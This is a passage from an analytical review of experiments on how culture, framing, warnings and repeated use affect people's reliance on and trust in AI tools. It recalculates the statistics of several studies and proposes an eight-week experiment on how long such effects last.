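The Indian figures from the two studies are almost the same, while the American figure fell by half. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, by a rough calculation. Gao and colleagues told recruits that they were collecting personal stories, asked about memories as well as favorite foods, and gave the no-display arm a values survey before the writing. If one of these changes was responsible, it affected Americans far more than Indians. The two studies also recruited people separately, so their American participants may have differed.

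Language may explain some of the gap between the countries. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who write in a second language find inline suggestions more appealing than native speakers do. English isn't the first language of most Indians, and a suggested phrase saves more effort when the writer would otherwise have to search for words.

The time savings don't clearly support this explanation. With suggestions, the average time per text was 35% shorter for Indians (180 seconds instead of 278) and 30% shorter for Americans (161 instead of 232), and the gap between the two groups could easily be chance. Indians accepted more suggestions for a similar benefit, so each suggestion seems to have helped them less. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Indians may have kept relying on the AI beyond the point where it helped, or may have needed more effort to edit Western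 suggestions to fit.

But their evidence on editing is weak. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The researchers drew 100 random samples from each group's texts, calculated the percentage in each sample, and ran a t-test that treated those percentages as independent observations. Since researchers can draw as many samples as they like, this test can make any difference look significant. The gap is about four percentage points, with a standard error of around six.

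The Indian and American participants in Gao and colleagues' study also differed in age and education. Of the 73 Indians, 48 were under 35, compared with 22 of the 76 Americans. All but three of the Indians had finished university, while about 30 of the Americans hadn't. Younger people or graduates might use AI more in any country. Agarwal and colleagues say that Indians on Prolific may know American culture better than most Indians do, because much of the paid work on the platform comes from the West. So neither study can show how much AI text a typical Indian or American would use.

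### Did the chart lower reliance in both countries?

The clearest result in Gao and colleagues' study was the difference between the no-display and values-only arms. The table shows this difference for each country. The last two rows are recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of text, no-display arm | 51.0% | 21.9% |
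| AI share of text, values-only arm | 35.7% | 11.3% |
| Fall in percentage points | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| Relative reduction | 30% | 48% |
| Published margin of error for the relative reduction | 29.6% to 30.7% | 47.5% to 49.2% |
| Recalculated margin for the fall in points | 1 to 29 | −1 to 22 |
| Recalculated margin for the relative reduction | 3% to 57% | −3% to 100% |

The published margins can't be right. They imply that the researchers measured the Indian reduction to within about half a percentage point, although each arm had only 20 Indians and their use of AI text varied enormously. The standard deviation was 0.289 in the no-display arm and 0.336 in the values-only arm. Each arm had 40 Indian texts, so even if every text counts as independent evidence:

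standard error = √(0.289² ÷ 40 + 0.336² ÷ 40) ≈ 0.070

A 95% margin is about two standard errors in each direction, or 14 percentage points. The true fall among Indians could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points, which is 3% to 57% of the no-display level. The published margin is about 50 times narrower. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, a margin that narrow would require about 2,500 times as many, or around 100,000 Indians instead of 40.

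Gao and colleagues say they used Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for the ratio of two averages. Applying it to their published figures gives a reduction of 3% to 52% for India, and anything from an 82% reduction to a 4% increase for the United States. The method is sound, so the mistake is probably in how they applied it.

The margin of error for the American result includes zero effect, and the Indian margin only just excludes it. Both margins are too narrow because they treat each person's two texts as independent. If the AI shares of a person's two texts are correlated above about 0.2, the Indian margin includes zero too.

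Analyzing the countries separately still strengthens the main result. Calculating the fall within each country and then averaging the two removes the variation due to the gap between Indians and Americans. The average fall is 13 points, with a t value of about 2.9, up from 2.5 in the published test. The result now meets the researchers' threshold if the correlation between a person's two texts is below roughly 0.75, compared with about 0.37 for the original test. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference between the arms, but the arms also differed in when they took the values survey.

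The other two arms with a chart also used less AI text than the no-display arm in both countries:

| Fall compared with the no-display arm | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-first arm | 9.8 points (19%) | 2.4 points (11%) |
| Comparison arm | 2.8 points (6%) | 4.1 points (19%) |

(The paper's text gives the AI share for Indians in the comparison arm as 38.2%, while its table gives 48.2%. Only the second figure fits the overall Indian average, so the table above uses it.)

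Within each country, all three falls are measured against the same control group of 20 people, so the six falls are weaker support than six independent results would be. If one country's control group happened to like autocomplete more than most people do, all three chart arms there would appear to have reduced reliance. None of the four smaller falls is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The narrow margins can mislead, as the acceptance rates show. Americans accepted 4.5% of suggestions in the no-display arm and 5.7% in the values-only arm. With the published margin, the relative increase is between 23% and 30%, which would make it almost certain that the chart led Americans to accept more suggestions. Gao and colleagues treat the increase as real and argue that Americans must have added more of their own text to make up for it. But the difference is 1.2 percentage points with a standard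 error of about 3, so it may be due to chance.

### Did it work better in one of them?

The fall was larger in India in percentage points but larger in the United States in relative terms, so which country responded more depends on the measure. If the chart had caused a fall of exactly 13 points in each country, the relative reduction would have been 25% in India and 59% in the United States.

Percentage points better show how much the writing changed. In a 50-word text, the drop is about eight words for an Indian participant and five for an American. The relative reduction better shows how much of people's existing AI use the chart removed. Americans also had less room to cut back. In their no-display arm, the standard deviation was larger than the average, which usually means that many texts contained little or no AI text.

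The difference between the countries could easily be chance, whether it is measured in points or as a relative reduction. Reliance fell 4.7 points more among Indians than among Americans, but the margin of error runs from 13 points less to 23 points more. Gao and colleagues tested whether Indians and Americans differed in overall reliance, but not whether the chart affected them differently. They write in their discussion that the chart lowered reliance regardless of people's backgrounds, and in their conclusion that its effect depends on people's backgrounds, but the data can't establish either claim.

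Gao and colleagues had about 20 people per arm in each country, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests they would have needed about 180 to reliably detect a 10-point difference between the two countries' falls. They described their analysis by country as exploratory, and they had chosen their sample size to compare arms rather than countries.

Indians who saw the chart before writing still used much more AI text (36%) than Americans who saw no chart (22%). A company that wants to protect Indian writers from Western suggestions might therefore achieve more by improving the suggestions than by describing the AI's values.

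### Do people keep more AI text when its style is familiar?

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI drafts in two styles. High-context writing, which is more typical of Japan, is indirect and leaves much for the reader to infer. Low-context writing, which is more typical of the United States, is direct and explicit. The study varied the drafts themselves rather than their description, so it didn't test framing.

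| Share of the AI draft that people kept | High-context draft | Low-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 90.4% | 86.9% |
| American participants | 93.7% | 94.5% |

Japanese participants kept significantly more of the draft in the style typical of their country, while Americans kept almost the same amount of both drafts. A significant result in one country and a nonsignificant one in the other don't show that the countries differ. That requires a direct test of the difference between them, which here is less than three percentage points. The Americans also kept so much of both drafts that they could hardly have kept more of the familiar one.

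Americans used much less AI text than Indians when they wrote with an autocomplete, but in the email study they kept slightly more of it than Japanese participants did. Every group in the email study kept far more AI text than participants used in the autocomplete studies, presumably because deleting and rewriting a finished email takes more work than ignoring a suggestion. How much AI text people use may depend on the kind of tool at least as much as on their country.

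### Do people in different countries prefer human or AI advisers?

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023; a different team from Agarwal and colleagues) compared 302 Indians with 351 people from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations. About three quarters of the OECD participants were European. Everyone played a drone operator who had to save people in a rescue mission or limit deaths while stopping a terrorist attack. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to weigh the number of people they might save against the chance of saving anyone.

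Each person received advice from a human expert in one part of the game and from an AI in another, in random order. Both experts recommended the safer option half of the time and the option with the higher expected benefit the other half. This is a comparative framing, with a human adviser as the comparison, and the researchers tested it in both populations. Afterwards, participants rated how capable and how moral each adviser was. Agrawal and colleagues' regression gives these average ratings:

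| | India | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability | 5.22 | 5.66 |
| Human's capability | 5.46 | 5.14 |
| AI's morality | 4.99 | 4.35 |
| Human's morality | 5.64 | 4.98 |

Indian and OECD participants both rated the human as more moral than the AI, by nearly the same amount. But the Indian participants thought the human was more capable, while the OECD participants thought the AI was.

According to a summary of the study published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, neither Indian nor OECD participants clearly favored one kind of adviser when deciding whose advice to follow. If they had followed the adviser they thought was better at the task, Indians would have followed the human more and OECD participants the AI. The type of mission affected the two populations' reliance differently. The study measured reliance by how often people's choices matched the advice, which may have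 missed small effects. The advisers never recommended a clearly bad option, so someone who ignored them would still have matched their advice quite often.

It isn't clear that culture explains the disagreement about capability either, because the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers recruited OECD participants through Prolific and Indian participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online work. The Indian participants were older on average (35 versus 25), fewer of them were women (24% versus 58%), and more had studied mathematics (81% versus 36%).

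Agrawal and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but their adjustment couldn't settle the question. In their regression, they assumed that age and mathematical training affect a person's trust in the human and AI advisers equally. The adjustment therefore couldn't change the estimated difference in how the two populations compared humans with AI, and that estimate was exactly the same with and without it.

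A much larger study also found a gap between trust and influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries and compared AI and human advisers on moral questions. Some of the advice was utilitarian (it favored the best overall outcome, even if that meant sacrificing one person to save five), and some was deontological (it followed a rule, such as never killing an innocent person). People generally trusted human advisers more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they tended to shift their moral judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

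These results combine all 12 countries, so they show that the pattern is not limited to one Western population, but they don't show that it holds in every country. People in some countries could have trusted the AI more, or ignored it, without this being visible in the average. Landes, Francis and Everett found a similar pattern in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, though they did not compare countries. Their participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas.

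Preferences between humans and AI also depend on which human people have in mind. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, compared trust in China and the United States. In both countries, people trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than people they were only distantly connected to. The study compared attitudes and did not test the effect of a message or whose advice people follow.

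### Does a humanlike chatbot earn more trust in some countries?

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* first compared how human the same chatbot seemed to 1,100 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their country's language about everyday subjects such as food, then rated it from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike).

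The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the scores, which makes the gap look clearer than it would if they had chosen the groups in advance. Differences in how people use rating scales and in how naturally GPT-4o writes in each language could also contribute to the gap.

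They then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. Some people talked to a plain chatbot with a robot emoji. Others talked to one that had a human name and emoji, wrote informally and paused like a person, one that was warm and asked friendly questions, or one that did all of these things. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Like the email experiment, this one changed the AI's behavior as well as its presentation, so it is only partly a test of framing.

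People rated the version with all of the humanlike features 0.39 points more human than the plain one on the five-point scale. But they didn't trust it more in the game where they chose how many points to send to the AI. The average amounts were almost identical (p = .97), with about 600 people in each of the two groups.

The researchers also looked at each country separately. In Brazil, humanlike design made people say they trusted the AI more, were more likely to use it again and saw it more as a friend. In Japan, people said the opposite after talking to the version that had a human name and style but wasn't especially warm. The paper concludes that design choices that build trust in one country may reduce it in another.

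That may be true, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory, and each version had only about 100 people per country. Comparing three humanlike versions with the plain one in six countries, on five measures of trust and engagement, makes 90 possible tests. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, four or five of those tests would come out significant by chance. The Japanese result also concerns one particular version, so the Brazilians and Japanese may not have been reacting to the same features.

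A follow-up could test the difference between Brazil and Japan directly. The researchers would record their prediction in advance, show people in both countries the same two versions of the chatbot, and recruit enough people to compare the effects. We would also learn more about reliance if the chatbot gave advice, some of it wrong, and the researchers recorded who followed it. Chatting about food and sending points to an AI don't show whether a Brazilian who sees a chatbot as a friend would also follow its wrong advice.

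## How long do the effects last?

Researchers don't yet know whether describing an AI differently changes how people use it beyond the first session. Gao and colleagues collected both texts from each person in one sitting. In their research on political warnings, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked for people's opinions right after a single conversation, as did Orchinik and Rand in theirs.

An effect could last in different ways. Suppose somebody reads a warning and then argues with an AI about rent control:

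- A month later, is that person still less persuaded about rent control than someone who read no warning?
- If they discuss immigration with the AI next week, without a new warning, will they still resist?
- If the app shows the same warning every day, will they still read it after a month?

The answers may differ, and the closest evidence on each comes mostly from research on other kinds of message. Gao and colleagues' data could at least show whether the chart had less effect on the second text than on the first, but their published comparison combines the two texts.

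### Does a single message still work weeks later?

Psychologists have studied a similar question with inoculation, which means teaching people about a misleading claim or tactic before they encounter it, to help them resist it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this protection fades in five experiments with 11,759 people. In the first, people read a message about attempts to deny the scientific consensus on climate change. Immediately or some time later, they saw a misleading petition and estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In the second, people played a game that teaches manipulation tactics by having players spread fake news.

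| When people took the test | Message read once | Message read again after about 8 days | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 | | 0.78 |
| After 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | | 0.24 (not significant) |
| After 29 days | 0.28 | 0.48 | Not significant |

The figures are effects in standard deviations, relative to people who had no inoculation. The message lost about half its effect in eight days and about 60% in a month. A second reading seemed to help, but the difference between reading it once and twice could be due to chance (p = .085). The second reading clearly improved people's memory of the message but didn't make them more motivated to resist misinformation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main predictor of how long protection lasts.

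If the effect of Orchinik and Rand's warning faded at the same rate, it would fall from about 2 points to 0.8 points out of 100 after a month. Detecting the smaller effect would take about seven times as many people, so a modest follow-up study could find nothing even if the effect remained. The effect of Gao and colleagues' chart might fade faster, because 15 survey answers are probably harder to remember than a message about one false claim.

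Researchers would also need to test protection directly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people spent 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The exercise improved their AI literacy and made them harder for an AI to persuade, but their literacy scores didn't predict how far the AI persuaded them. A quiz a month later could therefore show that people remembered the lesson without showing that it still protected them.

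A warning's effect can also depend on whether the attempt at persuasion has begun. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined earlier research on warning people that someone is about to try to influence them. Warned people resisted the appeal once they heard it, but on topics that mattered less to them, they moved toward the persuader's position before hearing any arguments. A warning read days before a conversation may therefore work differently from the warnings in these experiments, which came immediately before it.

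### Does experience with the AI replace the description?

One prediction is that an AI's first description matters less as people use the AI and learn what it is like. For example, in Ming Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, the AI's stated accuracy stopped mattering once people learned how it had done on their own cases.

The opposite prediction is that a description's effect lasts because the description shapes people's experience of the AI. This might happen through the feedback loop that Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for, or because the description leads people to stop using the AI before they find out that it is useful. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results fit the second possibility, since their strongest warning made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

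Early reluctance can fade within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one instructed to personalize its advice. After the first day, people with a personalized chatbot reported lower uptake of its advice than people with an ordinary one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Reported uptake then rose every day in all groups, and fastest among people whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire about them. By the fifth day, the gap between that group and the ordinary chatbot's users had roughly halved.

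That experiment varied the chatbot's behavior instead of its description, and it relied on what people said about taking advice. The analysis also excluded the roughly 10% of people who dropped out after the first day, some of whom may have disliked the chatbot. Still, the experiment suggests that single-session studies can overstate how much a first impression matters.

Experience can also lower reliance if people find out when the AI is wrong. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting rearrests, some people learned the true outcome after each of the first 15 cases. Nobody received this feedback on the next 15, but those who had received it earlier still followed the algorithm less. Among people whose algorithm had rarely agreed with them at first, final answers matched its predictions 66% of the time if they had received feedback and 76% if they had not.

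The algorithm was right about two thirds of the time in general, and the researchers chose many hard cases, so people who received feedback repeatedly saw it make mistakes. Feedback on a more accurate AI might have increased reliance instead.

The effect of a description may last longer when people never learn whether the AI was right. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about Diwali gets no score for it, so using the autocomplete may do little to confirm or correct what the chart showed. Regular use doesn't necessarily make people better judges either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, a chatbot raised people's accuracy at telling true information from false by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged without help later in the same session, declined over the four weeks.

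At least one effect on trust has lasted after people had some experience with the system. In *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, Verberne, Ham and Midden gave 111 people in a driving simulator a virtual driver that was either similar to them or not. People trusted the similar driver more, both before and after it drove them. But the researchers measured trust over a short period, and people may have kept noticing the similarity during the drive. Gao and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw their chart only before they started writing.

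Many people will have used chatbots for years before they see a new warning. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, point out that people often hear about a risk only after taking it safely. *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience* found that the amount of earlier experience made no difference to the effect of warnings in a series of risky choices, although the researchers had predicted that warnings would have less effect after more experience. The labels could also lead people to take more risks.

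### Do people stop noticing repeated warnings?

*The Transparency Trap* notes that when an app shows the same disclaimer whatever the topic or risk, people may start to treat it as background text. Psychologists call this habituation. An app might avoid it by showing a warning only when there is a specific reason for one.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind for two weeks with 45 people in the United States who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI to check for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the results in the first week and showed them in the second.

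Even this selective system flagged 44% of replies in the second week. That came to about 24 separate warnings per person after the researchers grouped repeats of the same problem. When people rated the flags they saw, they called a third of them unhelpful.

The flags had little apparent effect on what people typed next. People asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .32). Yet 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 said they were checking chatbots' answers more than they had before.

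The logs may have missed some checking, because they wouldn't show whether someone had looked up a claim on another website. But what people reported later is weak evidence too, since they may remember themselves as more careful than they were. There was also no comparison group without flags in the second week. Because the comparison combines that whole week, it can't show whether people paid more attention to the first flags than to the last.

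Flagging only some replies may also increase trust in the rest. One participant felt more comfortable trusting unflagged replies. During the week with visible flags, people reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often than before (2.9 on a five-point scale, down from 3.6). Elangovan and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less need to check answers themselves while the tool was doing it.

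### How long does AI persuasion last?

Researchers have followed the effects of AI persuasion for much longer than the effects of warnings against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after they had discussed British policy issues with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. In a separate experiment on charity, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

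Earlier studies, including Thomas Costello and colleagues' 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, had follow-ups of one or two months. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who had discussed a misconception with an AI believed the misconception less after 10 days than people who had read a textbook passage. After two months, the difference between the groups was smaller.

The benefit of a warning could disappear for two reasons. People who read no warning might gradually return to their original opinions, so there would be little persuasion left for the warning to prevent. Or people who read a warning might forget it but remember the AI's arguments, and end up as persuaded as those who read none. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the sleeper effect. The difference between the groups would shrink in both cases, so to tell which had happened, researchers would need to report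 how far each group's opinions had moved from where they started.

Contacting the participants in the warning studies again would be a cheap first step, but it might not show whether the effects last. If the effect of Orchinik and Rand's warning shrank as much as the AI's influence did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about 0.3 points would remain. Orchinik and Rand's 3,208 participants would be too few to detect an effect that small.

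### What experiment would show whether the effects last?

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes over repeated use. They propose separating the effect of a first exposure from the effect of getting used to it. Their method concerns access to an algorithm, but the same reasoning works for a message about one:

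effect after repeated exposure = effect of a first exposure + habituation effect

Suppose that in week 5 a chart of an AI's values lowers the AI's share of text by 8 percentage points among people seeing it for the first time, but by only 3 points among people who have seen it every week. The habituation effect is the difference, 5 points.

An eight-week experiment could measure both by giving people the chart on different schedules, adapted from Wang and Baiocchi's design:

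| Arm | When people see the chart |
|---|---|
| Never | At no point |
| Once | Before the first session |
| Always | Before every session |
| Late start | Before every session from week 5 |
| Early stop | Before every session until the end of week 4 |

Comparing "once" with "never" each week would show how fast the effect of a single exposure fades. Comparing "always" with "late start" at the beginning of week 5 would measure habituation, and comparing "early stop" with "never" from then on would show what remains after the reminders end. Eight weeks should be long enough to see whether an effect drops quickly and then levels off, since research cited in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that detecting such a pattern takes at least four weeks.

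The software would log how much AI text people used in their writing. Some tasks should also have correct answers, with advice that is sometimes wrong. A random half of the participants should learn the outcomes. If people come to rely on their experience instead of the description, the differences between the arms should shrink faster among those who get this feedback.

Researchers could also randomly assign people to use the AI daily or weekly. If people forget the chart, its effect should fade at about the same rate in both groups. If they come to rely on their own experience instead, the effect should fade faster among daily users. If a description sustains itself, its effect should hold steady or grow.

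Asking people about the chart too often could prolong its effect. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which a game's protection wore off after two months, but lasted for three when people took repeated tests. The American Psychological Association reports in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that brief reminders can extend protection to three months or more. Each participant should therefore answer questions about the chart only once, at a randomly chosen time.

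The experiment should run in several countries, with people in each country randomly assigned among all five arms. Reliably detecting an effect half as large as the one in Gao and colleagues' values-only arm would take about 300 people per arm in each country, by a rough calculation from their figures. An experiment in three countries would need about 4,500 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

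Dropouts could also bias the results. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, 7.9% of the control group left after random assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the groups that saw warnings. Those differences could be due to chance, but eight weeks of reminders might drive away the people who find them most annoying. Researchers should report how many people left each group and how much AI text they had been using before they left.
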